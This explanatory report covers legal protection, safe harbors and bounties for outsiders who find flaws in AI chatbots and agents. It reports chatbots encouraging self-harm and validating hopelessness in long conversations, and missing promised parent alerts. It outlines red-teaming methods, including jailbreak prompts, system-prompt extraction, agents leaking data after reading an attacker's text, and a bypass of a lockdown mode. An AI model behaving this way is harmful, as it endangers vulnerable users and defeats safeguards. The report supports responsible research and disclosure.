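# Protecting and rewarding outsiders who find flaws in AI systems

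## What outside finders of AI flaws do and what they risk

Finders of AI flaws are people outside an AI company who discover that one of its systems behaves unsafely, insecurely or against the company's own rules. Some are academics, others work for consumer groups, government agencies or security firms, and many are customers who ran into something alarming while using a product. AI companies test their own systems, but outsiders keep finding problems in products that millions of people already use. The company may thank the finder and fix the problem, or it may give no reply, close the finder's account or threaten to sue.

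Two other groups have done similar work for longer. Volunteers known as sleuths expose errors and fraud in scientific papers, and security researchers report weaknesses in software. Many proposals for protecting and rewarding AI finders borrow from one group or the other, so it matters how closely each group's situation resembles theirs.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

The widest term is *flaw*. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the channels for reporting AI problems and presents a shared form, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or unwanted effects. If a companion chatbot (a product built to act as a friend or partner) agrees with a depressed user that nothing will ever improve, that is a flaw, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

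An *incident* is an event that has led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. In 2023, for example, an eating-disorder support chatbot repeatedly recommended weight loss, calorie restriction and frequent weighing. It was taken out of service after users reported it, according to *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026).

A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. If a chatbot for teenagers promises to alert parents when a child talks about suicide, but the alert never arrives, that failure is a hazard even before it leads to an incident.

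Longpre and colleagues define *vulnerability* and *hazard* in the same words, noting only that security professionals use the first term and safety engineers the second. Their form separates the two with a question about whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. In this report, *vulnerability* therefore means a flaw that someone with bad intent could exploit. In November 2026, for example, researchers got around ChatGPT's "Lockdown Mode" with HTML pop-ups and reached a user's entire chat history, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*.

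A *behavioral flaw* is a flaw in how a model acts, such as flattering users or encouraging self-harm, and often has no single technical fix. Because it needs no attacker, it falls outside much of the existing reporting system. Three of the four developer forms in the FLARE-AI survey cover only vulnerabilities.

### Who finds flaws, what they see and what they can lose

An *independent researcher* tests a system without a contract or invitation from its developer and sees roughly what a customer sees. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that when a chatbot declines a request, the researcher often cannot tell whether the model refused, a separate filter caught the input or the website cut the answer short. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system on purpose to expose its weaknesses.) They also found that leading AI companies'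 terms of service, which each user accepts, prohibited research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension can also end a researcher's other projects, which may depend on the same access.

The 2024 paper also describes colleagues who picked milder topics, or shared their findings only with close contacts, because they feared what a company might do. This account comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it is good evidence that the fear exists but weak evidence of how common it is.

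An *invited evaluator* works by agreement with the developer and may see a model before its release. The evaluator's main risk is not being invited back. Longpre and colleagues (2024) warn of conflicts of interest when a company chooses its own auditors, and report a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI helped them get into its access programs.

Ordinary users find flaws without setting out to test anything. They see only their own conversations, but these can run for months and involve real distress, which a planned test can only imitate. Users discovered the problem with the eating-disorder chatbot, for example. They also bear the harm themselves, and their reports can go unanswered. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT content through OpenAI's form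 for the European Union. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The result is discouraging, although twenty reports from one account make a small test.

An *employee whistleblower* works for the company and so is not a finder in the sense used here. Employees can see internal test results and unreleased models, so they can show that the company knew about a flaw, whereas outsiders can show that the flaw exists. Whistleblowers risk losing their jobs and careers and being sued for breach of confidentiality, though separate statutes protect some of them.

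### What outside testing has caught

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, promising to notify parents of dangerous chats and to make the chatbot act less like a "friend". Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American family-media group Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, dated October 7, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. Chatterjee (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* for the American broadcaster NPR, reported that the chatbot also still talked to teenagers like a friend. Some protections held, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. The institute campaigns on the issue and called on OpenAI to stop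 marketing the product, so readers may discount its overall rating of "unacceptable risk". The alert result is harder to discount because it records only whether an alert arrived.

In a second case, a government body, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested six products in eight configurations. They used the same public interfaces as any customer, and the vendors did not take part. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes 960 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a language model played six characters, from teenagers to an elderly widow. The character had passive thoughts of suicide in half of the conversations and an explicit plan in the other half. A second model then marked each of the chatbots' replies for harmful behaviors, such as validating hopelessness or helping with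 a plan.

The share of conversations with at least five harmful behaviors varied widely between products. It was 76.7% for the companion app Replika and between 85.0% and 92.5% for three characters on Character.AI. Among general-purpose chatbots, it was 82.5% for Grok 4.3, 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. The graders scored Grok as recognizing the user's crisis in 85% of conversations, so it would have passed a test that measured only whether the chatbot noticed the danger.

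The grading could be biased. Six experts approved the definitions of the harmful behaviors, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 applied them to the transcripts, and one of the tested systems was also OpenAI's. The order of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 should therefore carry little weight, but a modest bias could hardly produce a gap between 10% and 90%.

The Lockdown Mode bypass makes a third case, and the simplest, because OpenAI patched the hole.

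The companies' own tests may have missed these flaws, or the companies may have known about them and released the products anyway. Outsiders cannot tell which. Still, there are good reasons to expect outsiders to find flaws that insiders miss. Longpre and colleagues (2026) argue that developers cannot catch every critical flaw, particularly when people use a system in settings nobody considered during development. The Singapore team, for example, based its characters on local research on suicide and had them speak Singlish, the country's colloquial English, which a test team in California would be unlikely to think of.

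The finders in the first two cases, a state agency and a well-known advocacy group, also have standing, staff and presumably lawyers. A lone academic who found the same things would have much less support.

### Sleuths

A sleuth examines published research for signs of error or misconduct and reports what they find, usually unpaid and uninvited. Much of the work involves checking photographs of cells, mice and protein bands in biology papers for a single picture used to represent two different experiments. In *Misconduct Detection* (2025), Brookes, a heart researcher who has done this since 2011, judges intent largely by the number of alterations. A plain duplicate may be a pasting error, but a copy that has been flipped, resized and recolored is far less likely to be one. Other sleuths check arithmetic. For example, if ten people answer a question in whole numbers, their average cannot be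 3.47. Mu Yang, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, spends up to 30 hours a week on this work, and her reports have led to more than 300 retractions (formal withdrawals of papers) since 2022, according to *Scientific sleuthing* (Grove, 2026).

Sleuths can write to the authors, their university, the journal or the funder, or they can go public. Most now post on PubPeer, a website where anyone may comment on a published paper, anonymously if they wish. Journals and universities still decide whether to act, and both have reasons to hesitate. Brookes notes that the university officer who handles a complaint may also be a dean, with an interest in the accused scientist's grant money. Journals worry about their reputation and about lawsuits from authors.

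PubPeer's record suggests that the volunteers are often right and that journals are slow to act. *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that 20,784 papers had drawn comments before their retraction, about a third of all retractions since the site opened in 2012. The median time from first comment to retraction was ten months. In *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop (deevybee, 2026) found a larger share, 58%, among 800 highly cited papers retracted between 2021 and 2025. An earlier comment need not have caused the retraction, and both figures cover only papers on which somebody acted. Delgado-Quirós instead examined 17,244 papers discussed on PubPeer and found that only 21.5% of those deserving an editorial notice had received one.

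### Security researchers

Security researchers look for weaknesses in software that an attacker could use. Companies have sometimes threatened them with legal action or sued them, and Longpre and colleagues (2024) cite examples involving academics from 2001 to 2021. Over about three decades, the field nevertheless developed a process called *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the company first, the company prepares a fix, and the finder publishes after the fix or after a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a widely used guide to this process and helps when a weakness affects several companies. A public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, gives each weakness its own number.

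A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws within a stated scope. Governments also support disclosure. US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to adopt coordinated disclosure, and in 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. "Good faith" means testing in order to find or fix a flaw, taking care to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve safety or security.

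### Where the comparisons hold and where they fail

| | Published paper | Conventional software | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect it | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy or an account | Account holders, each seeing only their own output |
| Does it stay the same? | Yes, under a permanent identifier | Usually until the next numbered version | It can change without public notice |
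| What proves the flaw | An image or a number on the page | Steps that others can usually repeat | Often a rate over many runs |
| Usual remedy | Correction or retraction | A patch | A patch for some vulnerabilities; retraining or filters for behavior |

Sleuths and AI finders both bring unwelcome evidence, mostly uninvited, to an institution that would be harmed by acting on it, and both can expect questions about their motives. Brookes argues that recipients should examine the content of an allegation before the person who makes it, advice that suits AI companies as well as journals.

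A duplicated image stays on the page, where any reader can check it ten years later without the author's consent, but a chatbot's answer appears in one person's account, which the company can close. Longpre and colleagues (2024) observe that this gives AI developers more control over who examines their products than search engines or many social media platforms have. The company can also change the model overnight. Liao and colleagues call their results a snapshot because companion apps change without public version numbers. After a change, a developer can truthfully reply that the behavior no longer occurs, and the finder has no old copy to test. Dated transcripts and repeated runs therefore matter more to an AI finder than to a sleuth. The AI finder also has fewer places to take a complaint. If a university ignores a sleuth, the sleuth can try the journal or the funder, but often only the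 developer can change a hosted model.

Software security is the closer analogy for vulnerabilities. The product belongs to a company, testing it may break a contract, and early publication may help attackers, so a private report followed by a patch makes sense. The Lockdown Mode case ended in such a patch.

The match is poor for behavioral flaws. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, and Longpre and colleagues (2026) note that models lack distinct exploited and unexploited states. In the Singapore test, the two safest systems, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, still produced at least one harmful behavior in 48.3% and 46.7% of conversations, respectively. A developer can lower such a rate, but until somebody decides what rate counts as fixed, a rule to publish after the fix doesn't set a publication date. Several companies' models may also share one flaw. Conventional software has coordinators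 to deal with this problem, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence of anyone passing reports between competing AI developers, so the finder has to notify each company separately.

### One researcher and three chatbots

The following sections return to one invented case. A university researcher pays for an ordinary account with a companion chatbot and poses as a lonely young adult. For the first dozen messages, the chatbot is sympathetic and sensible. As the conversation gets longer, it begins to agree that the user is a burden to others, and eventually it encourages self-harm. The researcher tries the same approach on models from two other companies and gets the same result. After a month, the researcher has a folder of transcripts but no lawyer and no contact at any of the three companies.

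The case resembles published findings. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) ran 1,674 simulated dialogues with Replika and found that it frequently mirrored or normalized talk of self-harm instead of redirecting it. Common Sense Media warned that ChatGPT "becomes less safe during extended conversations". Two users reportedly died by suicide after weeks or months of intensive conversation with companion chatbots. Those reports do not establish that the chatbots caused the deaths, but they explain why the researcher would be reluctant to put the folder away.

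Nor can the researcher count on the university. When Brookes faced legal threats over a blog about suspect papers, his employer regarded the blog as outside his faculty role, and he paid heavily out of his own pocket. The researcher's questions come in roughly this order:

1. Which laws and contract terms could the companies use against me for the tests I have already run?
2. Has any of the three promised not to sue or suspend researchers, and does the promise cover this kind of flaw?
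3. If there is no promise, does a statute protect me?
4. Where do I send the report, what should it contain, and what can I do if nobody answers?
5. When may I publish, and must I wait for the slowest of the three?
6. What do I do if a lawyer's letter or a wave of abuse arrives, and who pays?
7. If one company offers me a contract and deeper access, can I accept and stay independent?
8. Will anyone pay for the finding?
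9. Will my university count the work when it decides on my promotion?

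## Checking which laws and contract terms can be used against a finder

The university researcher has already tested three chatbots, so the urgent question is how the companies or a prosecutor could respond. A company will most probably close the researcher's account for breaking its terms of service. A lawsuit is much less likely, and a prosecution less likely still. The exception is sexual imagery of children, for which a finder can go to prison however good the motive. US law matters most because the largest chatbot companies are American, but a finder in Britain is also subject to British criminal law.

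### Unauthorized access: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US federal law against hacking. A person breaks it if they intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or exceed the access they have, and obtain information as a result. The law covers almost any computer connected to the internet.

Federal prosecutors can bring charges. The company can also sue, but it usually has to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, which can include the cost of investigating the intrusion. A simple first offense carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for financial gain, acted to further another crime or civil wrong, or took information worth more than $5,000. The statute has no exemption for research.

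In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use for police work. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. People exceed their access only when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases, not when they look at information they are allowed to see for a bad reason.

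However, the Court left open whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can. This matters to finders because AI companies rely heavily on contracts. One lower court had already considered similar facts in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), where university researchers wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fictitious accounts, which the sites' terms prohibited. The judge concluded that breaking those terms would not by itself violate the CFAA, but other courts need not follow that decision.

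On this reasoning, ordinary prompting should not count as unauthorized access. The researcher paid for an account, typed prompts into the box provided and read the replies the model wrote for that account. Posing as a lonely young adult hid the researcher's purpose, but it didn't give access to any restricted part of the company's computers.

A *jailbreak prompt*, worded to get around a model's safety training, is a slightly harder case because a company could argue that its safety filter is a gate. The better answer is that the filter controls what the model writes, not access to stored information. That answer fails if the prompt retrieves something behind a real barrier, such as another customer's chats or a password on the company's server. Anyone testing for leaks of that kind should therefore use two accounts of their own and try to reach one from the other.

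A company can also revoke authorization. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter, although breaking Facebook's terms alone would not have been enough. *New DOJ CFAA Enforcement Policy Offers Solace*, a client note from the law firm Foley & Lardner, advises businesses to send such letters because they may help prove that an intruder knew access was unauthorized. A company can send the same letter to a researcher, and continuing to test after receiving it is much riskier, even if the earlier testing was probably lawful.

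### The Justice Department's promise not to charge good-faith research

The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy applies to the CFAA. Its exact definition of good-faith security research, announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, has four parts:

- The person must access the computer "solely for purposes of good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction".
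- The thing tested or corrected must be "a security flaw or vulnerability".
- The person must work "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public".
- The resulting information must be "used primarily to promote the security or safety" of that class of devices, machines or online services, or of the people who use them.

The researcher's work clearly fits three of these, but it may not count as research on "a security flaw or vulnerability". Encouragement of self-harm is a behavioral flaw, and a prosecutor could argue that it has nothing to do with security. The same doubt applies to research on racial bias or sexual content.

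HackerOne (2024), which runs bug bounties for other firms, asked the department to explicitly protect good-faith testing of AI for "non-security harms". The department was sympathetic, and its computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office in April 2024 about the value of research into AI safety. But HackerOne (2025) told the government that the policy still did not explicitly cover tests for toxic content or unintended outcomes. In January 2026, its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). HackerOne has a commercial interest in more testing, but its reading of the policy is hard to fault.

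A defense lawyer could still borrow an argument from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. When it examined nearly identical wording in a copyright exemption for security research, the NTIA suggested that biased or discriminatory output might itself count as a "security flaw or vulnerability". The Copyright Office declined to adopt that reading, partly because nobody had formally asked to widen the exemption.

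The rest of the policy gives some protection to a researcher outside the definition. National Law Review explains that the department will charge access "without authorization" only if, at the time of access, nobody with the power to grant it had allowed it under any circumstances, and the defendant knew the relevant facts. A paying customer in good standing should easily avoid this charge. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Limits Application of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* adds that the department will not prosecute certain breaches of terms of service.

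The Justice Department's policy binds only federal prosecutors, and the department can change it. States have their own computer-crime laws. Companies can still bring civil claims, as Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) warned security researchers. The policy also doesn't protect someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner. A finder may claim a bounty the company has already advertised, but should never link a request for money to a threat to publish.

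### Breach of the terms of service

A researcher's main legal risk is breach of contract. AI companies publish usage policies that list forbidden uses, and violating a usage policy also violates the terms of service (Longpre et al., 2024). These policies usually forbid much more than illegal conduct. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that campaigns for legal protection of security research, told the Copyright Office that terms may also forbid bypassing safety mechanisms or limit how many prompts a user sends. A researcher who deliberately gets a model to encourage self-harm could break several of these terms at once.

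Only the company can enforce the contract, and it can do so without going to court. It can suspend the account immediately and, according to the Hacking Policy Council, block the user's email address, internet address and credit card. If it sues, it can seek damages and an order to stop. Contract damages normally compensate for proven loss, and the company would struggle to prove much loss from a few hundred chats on a paid subscription. The user could owe more under a clause requiring them to pay the company's legal costs. There is no general research exemption, so the finder depends on whatever safe harbor the company has offered.

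A company can win a contract claim against a finder even when a hacking claim under the CFAA would fail. LinkedIn tried for years to stop hiQ Labs, a data company, from copying public profiles. In 2022, an appeals court found that hiQ had raised serious doubts about whether the CFAA applied. Later that year, a district judge ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. That sum is a poor guide to what an academic might owe, because hiQ was copying data on a large scale to run a business.

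### Circumvention: section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act

Congress added section 1201 to copyright law in 1998 to protect digital works from piracy. It forbids bypassing or disabling (*circumventing*) a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. The standard example is breaking the encryption on a film disc. Researchers worried that getting around an AI model's guardrails might also count as circumvention, since the software behind a chatbot is probably copyrighted.

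Anyone injured by a violation can sue, and a court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each of 1,000 jailbreak prompts counted as an act, the minimum would be $200,000. Prosecutors can bring charges only for willful violations committed for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offense carries up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. Nonprofit educational institutions are exempt from the criminal penalties.

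Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption covers good-faith security research, but only on a lawfully acquired device or with the permission of the computer's owner or operator. It therefore does little for someone who tests a chatbot on a company's servers without permission.

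In the 2024 round, a petitioner named Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics supported a wider version that would cover other harmful output. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records the Register's recommendation to refuse, which the Librarian accepted. The reasons were better news for researchers than the refusal itself, because the Register thought that section 1201 probably did not apply to their methods:

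- **New accounts.** A person who opens another account after a ban still enters a valid password. Most district courts that have considered the point do not treat the use of valid credentials as circumvention, even without permission.
- **Rate limits.** These restrict how quickly a user can send prompts. Waiting longer between prompts is a way to comply with the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it. The Register also doubted, on thin evidence, that switching internet addresses was circumvention.
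- **Jailbreak prompts.** A filter or safety training does not require a password or similar step before the user gets access, and a nearly infinite variety of prompts will pass. The system processes a jailbreak prompt like any other. The Register reached a similar view of fine-tuning, in which a user trains a model further on new data and may weaken its safeguards.

The Register added that, if a copyright claim did arise, all four fair use factors would favor the researchers. She also worried that an unnecessary exemption might suggest that people without one were breaking the law.

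NTIA agreed on most points but not on the *system prompt*, the hidden instructions a company gives its model. NTIA thought using a jailbreak to extract those instructions would be circumvention, because the company had trained the model not to reveal them. The disagreement gives finders a reason to avoid extracting system prompts unless their research requires it.

A judge would probably take the Register's analysis seriously, though it does not bind a court. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* concluded that researchers threatened under section 1201 for these techniques may have grounds to call the threat bogus. Breaking encryption to study something other than security remains risky. Opening a new account after a ban is also risky because, even if it is not circumvention, a company could argue under the CFAA that the ban ended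 the researcher's authorization.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical-device repair. The security-research exemption should therefore be renewed, since the office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists it among the renewal requests. The office has sorted the contested renewal and the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on December 7, 2026, opponents' comments on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

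Anyone seeking an AI exemption needs better evidence than the 2024 petitioners had. The Register said they did not have to produce a threatening letter, but she found the lack of any concrete example significant. If a finder receives a section 1201 threat over prompts, it is worth keeping as evidence for a future petition.

### Material that is illegal to possess

Making, receiving or keeping images that are child sexual abuse material can itself be a crime. A finder may therefore break the law by testing whether a model will produce such images, even with full permission to use the model.

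US federal law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, and separate obscenity provisions reach some drawings and cartoons. Knowing possession carries up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the image shows a young child. Knowingly receiving or distributing such an image carries a minimum of five years. Prosecutors bring these cases, and research is not a defense. Someone with fewer than three images has a defense to possession if they promptly destroy them, or report them to law enforcement and hand over access, and let no one else see them. Attaching the image to a flaw report would forfeit that defense and could itself be distribution.

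Longpre and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 12 systems for reporting AI problems, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on such material. A finder who comes across it by accident should stop, make no copies and contact a lawyer or the authorities before writing to the developer.

British law creates the same problem. Making an indecent image of a child carries up to ten years in prison, and courts have treated downloading a file as making one. The "legitimate reason" defense applies to possession but not to making, so a tester who generates an image can't rely on it. In November 2025, the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize chosen organizations to test whether models can generate such images. It had in mind AI developers and child-protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse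 images online. An academic working alone would need to get authorization or work through an organization that has it.

The companion-chatbot researcher has only text about self-harm, which federal child-abuse-image law does not cover. The risk would change if the researcher posed as a child and the chatbot turned sexual, particularly if it could generate pictures. Canada's definition of child-abuse material also includes some writing. Possession laws cover other subjects too. In Britain, holding information useful to a terrorist can be an offense, although academic research can count as a reasonable excuse.

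### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

The Computer Misuse Act 1990, Britain's counterpart to the CFAA, makes it an offense to access programs or data knowing that the access is unauthorized. The basic offense carries a maximum of two years in prison. Prosecutors enforce the Act, and it contains no defense for research in the public interest. British courts have not settled whether breaking a chatbot's terms makes access unauthorized, so researchers in Britain have less reassurance than Americans have after *Van Buren*.

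Security companies have campaigned for years to add a defense. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. A defense worded around vulnerabilities could exclude researchers who find behavioral flaws, as the US charging policy may.

### What companies have actually used

The best-documented reprisals against AI researchers are account bans. When the artist Reid Southen tested whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from films, Midjourney banned him. He opened two more accounts to finish the work, and the company banned those too and kept the subscription fees. It also changed its terms to threaten "legal action or a permanent ban" against users who try to violate intellectual property rights. The Copyright Office found no evidence that Midjourney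 had threatened or brought a section 1201 claim over the new accounts.

Bans can also change what researchers study. One team testing jailbreak prompts left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main experiment, partly because repeated attempts led to suspension. It also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and reported no trouble, so enforcement evidently varied.

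Companies have used the CFAA and section 1201 against commercial opponents. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical for allegedly using prompts to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt. The claims included violations of the CFAA and section 1201, trade-secret misappropriation and breach of contract. Google brought a section 1201 case against SerpApi, a company that copies Google's search results. Techdirt's *dmca 1201* reports that a judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but allowed Google to try again. The OpenEvidence complaint shows that a company's lawyers are willing to describe prompting as hacking, although neither defendant resembles an academic testing whether chatbots encourage self-harm.

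In 2024, OpenAI accused *The New York Times* of hacking its products to obtain evidence for a copyright lawsuit. OpenAI made this argument in its defense and did not bring a hacking claim against the newspaper. The closest lawsuit against researchers involves the social media company X, which sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research on hate speech. X's claims included breach of contract and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A district judge dismissed the case in 2024, and X appealed.

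The 2024 rulemaking produced no example of a company using the CFAA or section 1201 against a good-faith AI researcher. The fear may still be justified, because private threats may never become public and frightened researchers may drop projects before a company notices them. But the lack of examples suggests that a finder should prepare more for a ban than for a trial.

### The researcher's risks in order

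No one counts how often researchers are threatened or banned, so the rankings below are judgments based on the law and the few known cases. They assume the researcher is in the United States, used valid accounts, saw only replies to those accounts, and generated no sexual images.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension or ban | High if the company notices the tests or receives a report under the researcher's name | Moderate; serious if other projects need the account |
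| Letter threatening legal action | Low to moderate, rising with publication | Moderate, because a lawyer costs money even if the threat is weak |
| Lawsuit for breach of contract | Low | High, mainly because of legal fees |
| Civil CFAA claim | Low; higher if testing continues after a ban or letter | High |
| Section 1201 claim | Very low for ordinary prompts | Potentially high if damages apply to each prompt |
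| Federal prosecution for hacking | Very low | Very high |
| Prosecution over child abuse material | Close to zero on these facts | Extreme |

Publication could also lead to a defamation claim over what the researcher wrote about the companies, rather than how the researcher tested their products.

The researcher can lower several of these risks before contacting anyone. They should save dated copies of each company's terms to show which rules applied during the tests. They should also move any other project that depends on the same account to a separate one, if the terms allow it. If one company then bans the researcher or sends a letter, the safest course is to stop testing that company's model, keep the existing transcripts and speak to a lawyer before opening another account.

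## Writing a company promise not to sue or suspend researchers

A company can remove much of the legal risk for researchers who find flaws in its AI systems. It writes the terms of service, decides whom to ban and would be the one to sue for breach of contract, so it can promise in advance not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith. Software companies have published such promises, known as safe harbors, for years, usually as a page or two attached to a bug bounty. The wording matters because a promise written for people who look for security bugs may not protect someone who shows that a chatbot encourages self-harm.

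### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed extending safe harbors to AI safety research in their March 2024 paper. They also report that researchers often wait for somebody else to go first and then copy that person's methods, and that some study text instead of images because images are more likely to cause offense. In a talk also titled *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers worry about their chances of being hired by the companies they test.

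The paper acknowledges that everyone in its informal discussions had chosen to do safety research, which leaves out anyone who was frightened off altogether. That could make the problem look smaller than it is. But the paper was also arguing for a safe harbor, which could have led it to overstate the problem.

The evidence on suspensions is somewhat firmer. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. To protect the researchers, the paper withholds most details except in the case of Reid Southen, a co-author who tested Midjourney with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether each suspension was unfair. Repeated bans can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees. The paper found evidence of an appeals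 process at only three of seven developers: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. These cases all predate March 2024, so they are weak evidence of how often companies suspend researchers now.

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. One is a *legal safe harbor*, in which the company agrees not to threaten or sue a good-faith researcher who follows its disclosure rules. The company treats the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives up claims under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waives any term of service that would forbid the work.

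The *technical safe harbor* protects the researcher's account. The company promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith research, and to reinstate anyone it penalizes by mistake. The authors suggest two ways to run it:

- **Delegated authorization.** The company lets universities, nonprofits or a government body decide who may do research. Each organization gets its own access keys and answers for any misuse traced to them. Meta has used the University of Michigan as a go-between for research on its social media data. The weakness is that a company may choose only a few partners and leave out its critics.
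- **Registration and appeal.** Researchers file a form before they start, giving their names, institution, topic, timetable and the parts of the usage policy they expect to break. If the company's systems flag the account, staff check the form before suspending it. A researcher who is suspended anyway can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who follows published criteria and decides within about 30 days.

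A small company could start with the second option, since it needs only a form, a named member of staff and an outside reviewer.

### Which research the promise covers

The broadest published text for AI is HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which the bug bounty firm launched in January 2026 for its customers to adopt. The statement protects testing for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". Encouraging self-harm is surely an unintended outcome, so the university researcher's work would qualify. A company that adopts the text also promises not to report the researcher for good-faith work, even if the tests bypassed technical protections.

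The statement covers research "reported to us while this program is active", which leaves it unclear whether tests done before the company joined would count. HackerOne also tells customers that adopting a safe harbor does not change the list of systems they have opened to testing, so a company could display the badge on its profile and still leave its chatbot off the list.

Few, if any, major AI developers appear to have adopted the text. The launch announcement, HackerOne (2026), names no adopter. It lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but the entry for the AI safe harbor is blank in the bounty rules that Anthropic posted on HackerOne in May 2026. This suggests but doesn't prove that Anthropic has not adopted it. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for software by default in new programs, but customers have to choose the AI version.

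The developers' own promises are narrower:

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, promises not to take legal action over research into technical vulnerabilities. It excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with what the models write. Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks and other safety issues, but the promise doesn't cover the testing that would uncover them. The 2026 bounty rules keep the same division.

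After reading a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic research related to model safety". Longpre and colleagues thought this came closest to a full legal safe harbor among the seven developers, though they found its limits unclear. The rules are now listed with OpenAI's bug bounty on the platform Bugcrowd, and researchers should check that they still include this wording before relying on it.

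In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate bounty for safety problems. It pays mainly for flaws in agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. For example, an agent might leak private data after reading an attacker's text. Jailbreaks are out of scope, except in occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological weapons. OpenAI may also consider other flaws that lead directly to user harm if there is a specific fix. A chatbot's gradual slide into encouraging self-harm leads directly to user harm but may have no specific fix.

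In February 2025, Google's general bounty rules set out what Google paid for but contained no promise not to sue. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's separate AI bounty excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads) and alignment issues. Google still encourages people to report them.

Microsoft's bounty terms, updated in November 2026, refer to legal protections for "good-faith security research", which leaves unclear whether research into behavioral flaws is covered.

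Cohere, a Canadian developer, had no safe harbor in 2024, but its usage policy allowed adversarial attacks on its models if the tester reported any prohibited output immediately and used it only to document the attack. A short permission like this may help researchers who study model behavior more than a long safe harbor for software bugs.

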